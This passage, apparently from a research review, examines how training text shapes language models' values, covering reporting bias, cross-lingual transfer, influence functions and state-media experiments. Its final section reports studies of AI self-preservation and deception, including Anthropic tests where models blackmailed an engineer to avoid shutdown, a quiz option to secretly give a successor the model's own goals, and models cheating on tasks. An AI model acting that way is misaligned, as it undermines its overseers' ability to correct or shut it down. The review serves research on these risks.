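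It is less clear whether models correct for reporting bias, and most of the tests concern physical facts. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi) found that models could partly recover common things that people rarely mention, but overestimated very rare things even more than the corpus overrepresents them. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones such as GPT-3 overcome some forms of the bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues against relying on size in models trained on captioned images, because people leave details such as the number of objects out of captions. Human learners who depend on language have similar trouble. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's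 beliefs about the colours of animals reflected how poorly sighted people's speech conveys this information.

In the survey of everyday norms, the four models were best at telling which societies disapproved more of kissing and flirting, and poor at it for talking or reading a newspaper. Their accuracy rose with the share of objections that called the behaviour vulgar (a correlation of 0.88). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss vulgarity more openly in text, so models learn more about how it differs between cultures. They call this provisional because their analysis covered only 15 behaviours.

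### Descriptions by outsiders

Reporting bias also affects who describes a culture. A woman in Osaka who writes in Japanese about a quarrel with her father has no reason to mention that she is Japanese, but a travel writer or foreign correspondent would name the country. When a user writes "I am from Japan", the prompt resembles text that names Japan, much of it written by outsiders. In the formula, some of the weight that should go to Japanese writers goes to people writing about Japan. This could be why Jeripity Venkata found that models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than surveys suggest.

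Wang and colleagues tested the idea on groups within the United States. They asked four models to answer questions as a member of a group, on topics such as immigration and what life is like in that group. They then compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 participants, who were either real members or outsiders imitating members. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". When models described life with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons.

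White people had an even higher count, 23 of 24, perhaps because they seldom mention their own race while other people do mention it. If so, the answers depend on who names the group in writing, and a group can be large and well represented online and still be described mainly by others. Prompts that used a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real members. This fits the explanation, because names accompany text that people write themselves. However, the models date from 2023, and the effect did not appear when the task was to label or paraphrase text.

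*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interviews about national cultures, in which a reporter talks to local people. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the American interviews, 42% of the Chinese ones and 73% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Words that stood out included "inclusion" and "individualism" in the American scripts and "piety" and "lantern" in the Chinese ones. A reporter writing for readers abroad might reasonably ask basic questions about Papua New Guinea, so sounding like an outsider isn't always a fault. Results for the same country also varied a good deal between models. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 51% of the Indian interviews, but Qwen's did in only 19%.

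### How values cross languages

Training a multilingual model on text in one language can affect the opinions it expresses in others. Each layer of the model updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages often produce similar hidden states, because a model that shares what it has learned across languages can predict text in all of them better. Training on English text that changes how the model handles a quarrel between a father and a daughter may therefore also change its answer in Hindi. Since the training data contains far more English than Hindi, most of the influence probably runs from English to Hindi.

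Some researchers have gone further and proposed that multilingual models work in English internally. The main tool for testing this is the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns hidden states into words. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used it on Meta's Llama 2 models. When a model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English "flower" before the last layers gave the Chinese character.

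Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended this to whole sentences in four open models. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in two of the models small grammatical words usually did not. For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four. The researchers also added numbers to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic. Numbers derived from English sentences worked better than numbers derived from sentences in the output language. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because the English-based numbers changed what the models wrote. The topics were words like "animal", so the experiment did not test whether the same is true of moral views.

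Newer work casts doubt on what the logit lens measures. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states. The logit lens detected a lot of English. A version with a learned correction for each layer detected much less, as did a method that compares a hidden state with those typical of each language. The researchers could not say which method was right, because there is no independent record of a model's "real" internal language. They tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models relied more on the user's own language in their middle layers, although the answers they formed there in English were usually more accurate.

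Finding English words in a model's middle layers doesn't show that the model has American values. The closest evidence for a link between internal language and culture comes from *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), which found a mixture of English and Japanese inside models built for Japanese. When the models were asked questions about culture, their middle layers first produced answers that fitted the culture of the internal language, and later layers then changed those answers.

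The language of a prompt is also an unreliable guide to the user's culture. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages, which made the models only modestly more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, switching from English to the local language while still naming the country made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice less individualist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

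*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested moral reasoning directly in 13 open models and six languages. The models' verdicts changed with the language. They agreed most with judgements collected separately from speakers of the same language in English, with an F1 score of 0.75, and least in Hindi, with 0.32. But one of the best models mostly weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where it put duties first. Only about 3% of the text in the models' traced answers matched training text word for word, so the models were not simply reciting passages. This pattern is what one would expect if models apply shared moral ideas across languages, but the study did not test that explanation by changing the training text in one language and measuring the answers in another.

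## Evidence that particular documents produce particular values

Researchers can connect a model's answers to its training documents by searching the corpus for text that resembles an answer, or by changing the training text and seeing whether the answers change. Searching takes fairly little computing but finds only resemblances. Changing the text can show what caused an answer, but it requires new training, which few research groups can afford for a large model.

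### Searching the corpus for an answer's phrases

OLMoTrace, a search tool for the open OLMo models, finds stretches of a finished answer that also occur word for word in the training text. It searches trillions of tokens quickly by using infini-gram, an index that covers phrases of any length. It discards short and common matches, because a phrase such as "it is important to" occurs nearly everywhere. It then retrieves documents that contain the remaining phrases and ranks them with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight.

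Farid and colleagues used this method on OLMo-2-32B, one of the models in their study of moral reasoning. They traced 26,382 English answers to moral questions and about 7,000 answers in five other languages. The matching phrases covered only about 3% of the text, and more than 90% of the documents retrieved for English came from DCLM, a filtered web crawl. By stage of training, 96.4% came from the main part of pretraining and 2.8% from post-training.

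These shares are weak evidence about where the model's moral views came from. DCLM makes up most of the model's pretraining text, so a search for almost any English phrase would return mostly DCLM pages. For Chinese answers, only about half of the documents came from DCLM, and a considerable part came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code and so an unlikely source of moral views. For Russian answers, DCLM's share was 18%, and the later stages of training supplied much more than they did for English. Farid and colleagues offer a possible reason: later training data contain many step-by-step explanations, which resemble the model's written reasoning. If so, the search matched the form of the answers rather than their moral content.

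The retrieved pages were mostly in the same language as the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). But most of the ten web addresses that came up most often for Arabic answers were in English, as were most of those for Hindi answers. Matches were concentrated in the middle of the reasoning, with fewer in the final verdict. Answers that agreed with the human judgements contained about as much matching text as answers that didn't, which suggests that the model didn't reach its correct verdicts by copying them.

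Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their matches don't show that any document caused a judgement. Suppose a model tells a woman that she is "allowed to set boundaries" with her mother, and OLMoTrace finds those words on a parenting blog. The model might have given the same advice without that blog, because thousands of other pages recommend it. The documents that most influenced the advice may not share any phrases with it.

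### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how much an answer would change if one document had slightly more weight in training:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's internal numbers, z is a document, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on that document. f is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the probability that the model advises someone to ignore their parents. ∇ means a list of slopes, one for each internal number, each showing how fast f or L changes as that number increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slopes of the average loss change as the internal numbers change.

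The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. With the minus sign, ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which training on the document would push the internal numbers. H⁻¹ shrinks that push where the rest of the corpus strongly constrains the numbers and enlarges it where the corpus barely constrains them. ∇f(θ) converts the movement into a change in the answer. A positive result means that giving the document more weight would raise f.

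The invented example about parents who dislike a partner can serve as a model with a single internal number, p, the probability of "ignore". With 100 such sentences, 70 for "ignore" and 30 for "obey", p is 0.7 after training. The loss on one more "obey" sentence has a slope of 1/0.3 = 3.33, and H is 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76. Since f is p itself, its slope is 1:

influence = −3.33 / 4.76 = −0.70

One sentence added to 100 has a weight of 1/100, so the formula predicts that p will fall by 0.0070. Retraining on all 101 sentences gives p = 70/101 = 0.6931, a fall of 0.0069, so the estimate is almost exact.

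The formula fails for large changes. With 100 extra "obey" sentences, it predicts that p falls by 0.70, to zero, but retraining gives p = 70/200 = 0.35. The formula assumes that each document's effect stays the same however many others a researcher adds, which is true only near the starting point. A moral default probably depends on thousands of documents that support it, so adding up their separate influences can misstate their combined effect.

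The formula is also impractical to compute exactly for large models. H has one entry for every pair of internal numbers, so a model with 32 billion of them would need about 10²¹ entries, too many to store. Researchers therefore replace H with an approximation that takes less storage and computation. They must also compute ∇L separately for every document they score, which takes roughly as much computation as training on that document. Scoring a whole corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining, so in practice researchers score a sample picked by some other method, and they miss any important documents outside it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers of large models usually stop earlier.

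An influence score estimates how a model would have answered without certain documents in its training data. To know whether the answer would have changed, researchers have to train the model without those documents, or at least train two copies on different text and compare the results.

### Adding partisan text to small models

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They built six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit. The centrist Reddit text came from forums that aren't about politics. They removed posts that a classifier labelled as hateful, because they wanted to study how text that looks acceptable affects a model. Then they continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

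To measure the effect, the researchers used the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements. One statement says that mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers. The test scores economic and social views separately, each from −10 to 10. Positive social scores are conservative or authoritarian, and negative ones are liberal. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". The researchers then compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "refute".

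Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most shifts were small. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora by 0.64. In an unusually large shift, left-leaning Reddit text moved that score from 2.97 to −3.03. Feng and colleagues concluded that the leaning a model gets from its first pretraining is hard to change, perhaps because the added corpora were small in comparison.

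They also trained some of the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. The detectors' overall scores were similar and didn't reflect differences in how they treated hate speech against particular groups and false claims from particular media sources.

All versions of a model had the same starting point, so apart from chance variation in training, the added text must have caused their differences. The experiment showed early on that ordinary partisan text can change a model's stated views. But RoBERTa dates from 2019 and can't hold a conversation or give advice, so the experiment's numbers can't predict the effect on current systems.

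### Six studies of state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the fullest attempt to trace text from its publisher to a chatbot's answers. It describes "institutional influence", in which a government can affect a model without owning, regulating or modifying it, by affecting what people publish online. Most of the work concerns China. The paper uses "state-coordinated media" to mean news articles that the Chinese state scripts for newspapers to print, and articles on Xuexi Qiangguo, a state-run app.

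| Study | What the researchers did | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the Chinese part of the CulturaX corpus for state-coordinated text | 3.1 million documents matched (1.64%), about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia | Shows that the text is in a corpus |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state media phrases | The models completed 3–10% of them almost word for word | Suggests that companies trained on such text |
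| 3 | Continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b on state media | After 6,400 documents, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80% of comparisons | Causal |
| 4 | Put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons | Causal for the prompt's language, not for the training text |
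| 5 | Repeated the comparison with questions from real users | The Chinese answer was again usually more favourable | The same as for study 4 |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries | Local-language answers were more favourable to the government where the press was less free | Correlational |

**The text in the corpus.** In the first study, Waight and colleagues compared documents by the five-word sequences they share, and found match rates as high as 24% among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, an account from one of the universities involved, reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still train on most of this text. The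 method could also match a page that quotes a state article at length to criticise it.

For the second study, the researchers picked 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. As the page *Memorization Evidence* on the project's website explains, they gave a model the first half of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. The models completed state media phrases at least as often as phrases from general web text. This is useful evidence about what undisclosed training data contains, since a model would almost never produce such an ending by chance, but it isn't evidence about opinions. A person can finish an advertising slogan for a product they dislike, and a model may complete a slogan without the slogan affecting its other answers.

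Only the third study changed a model's training data. The researchers continued pretraining copies of Llama-2-13b on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted state articles, other articles from state-controlled media, and general web pages from CulturaX. They then asked the copies about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer was more favourable than the original model's. If the added text had no effect, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time. With 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was roughly 80%.

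The 80% figure overstates the effect of state media, because any Chinese text made the answers more favourable. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the project's website, shows the results for all three corpora. Scripted articles had the strongest effect, other state media a weaker one, and general web pages the weakest. The effect specific to scripted articles is the difference between the results for the scripted corpus and the general one, CulturaX. Because CulturaX also contains some state-coordinated text, that difference would understate the effect. The 80% also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer sentence about the National People's Congress counts the same as a much more favourable answer.

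The added text was in Chinese, but it also changed answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with it. This is direct evidence that training text in one language can alter opinions expressed in another, which the evidence from hidden states and moral verdicts could only suggest. Because the effect was strongest where the languages share tokens, this result doesn't show how easily opinions transfer from English to Hindi, which have different scripts.

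### What the audits of commercial models can't separate

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can repeat the training experiment on GPT or Claude, so the researchers looked for signs of the same effect in the models' answers. If state media affects a model mainly through Chinese text, the same question should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English.

*State Media Influences LLM Responses* used 828 questions, made by filling 18 question patterns with names of leaders, institutions and countries. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. The 75.3% in the table is for questions about China. For questions about other countries, the annotators chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, which was no different from chance. So the model wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

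In the fifth study, researchers took 822 political questions in Chinese from ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o translate them into English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's government than the English one in nearly 75% of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. These results are less secure because language models judged the answers, and GPT-4o judged its own.

Both audits show that the language of the question changes the answer, but they can't show that state media is the reason. Some of the difference may come from the English training data, because much of the English writing about China is by foreign journalists who report on its politics critically. Post-training may also differ between languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* similarly points out that the region of a closed model's developer affects the training data, the supported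 languages and the moderation policy, and that an outside observer can't easily separate these influences.

The same problem is more serious in the comparison of 37 countries. The researchers chose countries where at least 70% of the main language's speakers live, so that most text in the language plausibly comes from that country. They wrote about 135 questions per country and measured media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index. For countries in the index's worst category, Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the local language was more favourable than its English answer 75% of the time, compared with 54% for countries in the category for good press freedom.

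Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They tend to be poorer, for example, and may have less text online. Outsiders write much of the English text about them, often because something has gone wrong there. Waight and colleagues call the result correlational and use it to check whether the pattern in the Chinese studies also appears elsewhere. It appears in dozens of other countries, which a cause specific to China could not explain, so state media is a more plausible explanation.

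These effects can occur without anyone planning to influence models. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the findings aren't evidence that companies tried to please governments, or that governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. But the researchers warn that governments now have a reason to use their media to influence chatbots. Hendrix (2026) reports this concern at greater length in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*.

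### The same audits on newer models

The published audits used older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases from memory, as one would expect of larger models, which generally memorise more text.

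These reruns differ from the original tests in how they were judged and which questions they counted. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the original tests mostly relied on one judge per family of models, while a panel of six language models judged most of the newer models. The reruns also left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions about other countries, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If a model refuses mainly the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones give an incomplete picture of it. Because of these differences, only the direction of the effect can be compared across generations of models, not its size.

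DeepSeek V4 Pro was also unusual in being highly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, so the gap between its answers in the two languages understates its leaning. Its training text and Chinese regulation are both possible causes. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that these causes overlap, because decades of censorship have changed the Chinese text that developers can collect.

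The reruns covered only tests that put questions to finished models. The causal evidence still comes from Llama-2-13b, which Meta released in 2023.

### Two encyclopedias on the same subjects

The corpora in the state media experiment differed in subject and style as well as in political slant. A newer experiment, reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), held the subject constant by using 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. Earlier research had found that Grokipedia's political content and cited sources lean further right than Wikipedia's. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues trained separate copies of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on one version of the articles or the other. They used QLoRA, which leaves a model's original weights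 unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Each copy made one pass through roughly 165 to 172 million tokens.

The researchers then tested how readily each copy accepted arguments from users with different politics. Language models played the users and argued for or against the political compass statements over five turns. The design separated the side a user took from the reasons they gave. For instance, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-leaning user might oppose it because the state is taking too much. Other language models judged whether the copy had accepted the user's argument by the end.

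The table shows how many percentage points more often the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning users, after adjusting for other differences between the debates.

| Model | No added text | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia | Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 | −8.5 |

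For the smaller model, training on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia made a difference of 14.4 points. The fair comparison is between these two trained copies, because training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by 3.1 points in one model and 5.7 in the other. Comparing the Grokipedia copy with the original model would wrongly attribute to Grokipedia's content an effect that further training on any encyclopedia articles might have.

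Elbouanani and colleagues describe the smaller model's preference as reversed because, in the unadjusted results, the copy trained on Grokipedia was most receptive to right-wing and especially radical right users. After adjustment, its preference of −1.2 points can't be distinguished from zero, so for left-leaning and ordinary right-leaning users it is safer to say that the preference disappeared. We also can't tell which feature of the articles was responsible, because the two encyclopedias may differ in length, tone and sources as well as political slant, and the experiment changed all of these together.

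This outcome is closer to a value assumption than an opinion about a government is, because a model that accepts one user's reasons more readily than another's for the same position is giving one kind of reason more weight. The profiles for right-leaning users included family, tradition and personal responsibility, and those for left-leaning users included equality and protection from domination. In another part of the study, where users chose their own positions, the original models' preference for left-leaning users was particularly large on statements about authority. But the researchers didn't report the effect of the two encyclopedias separately for authority, so the results don't show whether that preference changed.

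### Added documents and a full corpus

All three training experiments added text to a model that had already finished pretraining. An ordinary document is one of billions in a pretraining corpus, and the model continues to train on unrelated text afterwards. In the state media experiment, the added training used only the scripted articles, whereas matching documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. The researchers also tested the model soon after the added training, before much other text could weaken the effect.

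Llama 2 may also have been unusually easy to influence in Chinese. Its pretraining text was mostly English and included little Chinese writing about China, so a few thousand articles could make up a large share of its training on the subject. The same number would probably have less effect on a model with extensive Chinese training. This might explain why the effect looks so strong compared with most of the shifts that Feng and colleagues measured in English.

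The experiment could also understate the effect. CulturaX contains 3.1 million matching documents, about 480 times the 6,400 that the researchers added. They are also concentrated where they matter most, making up as much as 24% of the documents on some political subjects. Developers often finish pretraining with a smaller, selected corpus, as the makers of OLMo 3 did, so some documents in ordinary training also come late and have extra weight.

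The experiments support the claim that text with a particular slant can move a model's answers towards that slant. This held for models from four families (RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama and Qwen) and for several kinds of text. The experiments don't measure how much of any commercial model's outlook comes from a given source. To measure that, researchers would have to pretrain models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the documents of interest, as some have done with text about AI.

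### Attitudes to a government and a moral outlook

Most of this evidence also concerns politics, and an attitude to a government is much narrower than a moral outlook. A model can answer a question about China's parliament from text about that parliament. But a woman who asks whether to move away from her ageing parents mentions no institution or doctrine. A document's values would affect that answer only if the model applied them to a case the document never mentions.

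A model trained on state media that praises order, unity and respect for leaders might also become more deferential towards parents and employers. It might equally learn only that one government deserves praise. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders, institutions and politics, so their results fit either possibility. The political compass test covers more of morality, including women's duties at home, but Feng and colleagues used it on models too old to give advice. Elbouanani and colleagues tested recent models and measured which reasons they accept, but only in debates about political statements.

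A closer test would use two sets of family stories that differ only in their endings. The adult child follows their own plans in one set and their parents' wishes in the other. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set, then ask both copies for advice about parents and about something neither set mentions, such as whether to accept a manager's unreasonable order. If the copies differed only in their advice about parents, they would have learned a rule about families. If they also differed in their advice about the manager, the stories would have changed how they weigh authority in general.

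## How writing about AI shapes a model's stance on its own autonomy

One research group pretrained several models from scratch on corpora that differ mainly in their content about AI, to learn whether a model's willingness to accept human control depends on that content.

Most developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, either in post-training or in a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. Its training data includes novels, news reports and research papers about AI systems, and many of those systems lie to people or refuse to let anyone switch them off. The model acts by predicting what an AI would do, so it may behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the model.

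Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small experiment showing that a model can apply a description to itself. Researchers fine-tuned a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

### Where the idea came from

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the main experiment on the subject, credits several earlier essays, including one by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) and one by Joe Carlsmith (2024). The term "self-fulfilling misalignment" comes from Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that training a model to predict a blog post about powerful AI having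 bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He asked researchers to measure the effect and AI companies to act if it proved real.

Some evidence that writing about AI shapes a model's stance on its own autonomy comes from influence functions. For an answer in which a model preferred to keep running, the most influential document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Bronson Schoen, replying to TurnTrout, noted that the second most influential document was a story about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake. That story has no AI in it, so a model could learn about self-preservation from human characters alone. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article objected instead that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system could work out for itself that it should resist shutdown.

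In at least one commercial model, the source was easy to recognise. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that an early version sometimes took on the role of the deceptive AI in the company's own published research. It mentioned "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from those experiments, and the name is distinctive enough to leave little doubt about where the model got it. Ordinary deception or resistance to shutdown has no such detail to identify its source, and Turner told Transformer that the general idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

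### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web crawl. A final stage of 50 billion tokens added longer documents, higher-quality text and multiple-choice practice questions. The first model received all of this text, and the second received it with most of the pages about AI removed. The third received all of the text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, while the fourth received all of it plus synthetic documents in which they behaved well. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of all tokens.

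The filter was a blocklist that removed any page with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any page that mentioned an AI or a robot together with a word like "dangerous" or "deceives". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data in the final stage. The researchers wanted to catch nearly all writing about AI and accepted that they would lose many harmless pages. They replaced the removed text by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus.

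They tested the models with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject.

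For each article-based question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the misaligned action, and about 2,800 in which it takes the aligned action. They included research papers, news articles and science fiction passages. The researchers produced no documents for the textbook questions, which test whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

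All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The results after post-training come from tests with a system prompt describing the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The table also includes two models whose only training on synthetic documents came in an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining.

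| Training text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misalignment added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Alignment added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
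| Alignment added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Across the four main models, documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and almost as much on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them still chose the misaligned action about a quarter as often as the unfiltered model. Filtering helped less. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model had hardly seen an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the documents about well-behaved AI often showed one considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

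The synthetic text did little harm to the models' other abilities, lowering average scores on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The preference for aligned choices also persisted through a further 728 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions.

### The misalignment documents

The results of adding documents about misalignment are much less consistent. When these documents were spread throughout training, they raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions but had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%), the opposite of what a simple version of the hypothesis predicts.

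Tice and colleagues point to other research in which early exposure to undesirable behaviour made that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. A model that has learned to recognise such behaviour can more easily learn to avoid it. This might explain the 21%, but not why the documents had so little effect before post-training. The researchers also found that this model's misalignment fell sharply early in the final stage of pretraining, even though the proportion of misalignment documents hadn't changed. They have no clear explanation for this drop.

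Text added at the very end had the effect the hypothesis predicts. With about a tenth as much synthetic text, misaligned choices rose to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions, and the rates stayed above the unfiltered model's after post-training. So documents about badly behaved AI can change a model's choices in new situations, but the effect depends heavily on when the model sees them. Ordinary web text about AI is spread throughout pretraining, and the condition most like this had the weakest results.

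### How much the scores can show

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance and 51% is indistinguishable from it. A model that always chose the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model favoured one position most strongly, so some of the gap between it and the filtered model may reflect how consistently they answered rather than how willing they were to resist control. The 74% is well above chance, which makes it better evidence of harm than the more widely quoted rise from 45% to 51%.

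The textbook questions are also fairly similar to the training documents. The same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, about similar risks. A model could do well on both by learning to pick whichever option gives humans more control. That would still be a learned preference, but choosing a letter in a quiz is much easier than giving up an advantage during a long task. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, so the questions test only obvious cases.

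The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size whose developers used none of these documents, chose misaligned actions on 8% of the article questions under the same system prompt. Ordinary training can therefore reach the score that Tice and colleagues got with aligned documents. Only a small part of their post-training data concerned safety, and that part dealt mostly with harmful requests from users rather than with AI systems seeking power, so pretraining may have had more influence on their results. Each model cost about $35,000, so they could afford only one run for each condition and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

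### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has looked for the same effect in larger models that act on their own. In 2025 it published tests in which models working inside a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to remove behaviour that came from pretraining. Anthropic now favours the second explanation, because a reduced version of its post-training lowered the rate only slightly in a smaller model.

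Further training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%, even though the training material did not resemble the test. In a related experiment, models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning remained better aligned throughout.

Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026), but the experiments don't establish that. They suggest that the behaviour was present before post-training without identifying the texts that produced it, and the constitution documents could have reduced blackmail whatever its source. To test the claim about science fiction, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without it, and even then stories about desperate humans would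 remain in the corpus.

It is also uncertain how much stories about good AI help. Tice and colleagues tried adding such stories to the training data, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but they worked much less well than documents built around the test situations. Much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and a small model may not connect the events in it with a decision about its own successor. Anthropic's larger models may do better at this, but Anthropic combined its stories with constitution documents, so the effect of the stories alone is unclear.

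### Whether later training overrides it

After AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control, some readers told the group that such writing could cause what it warned about. The group's reply, *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*, is the most developed criticism of this idea. It argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. For instance, Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write online care less about them. The reply also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more on difficult tasks. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed nearly all of this effect.

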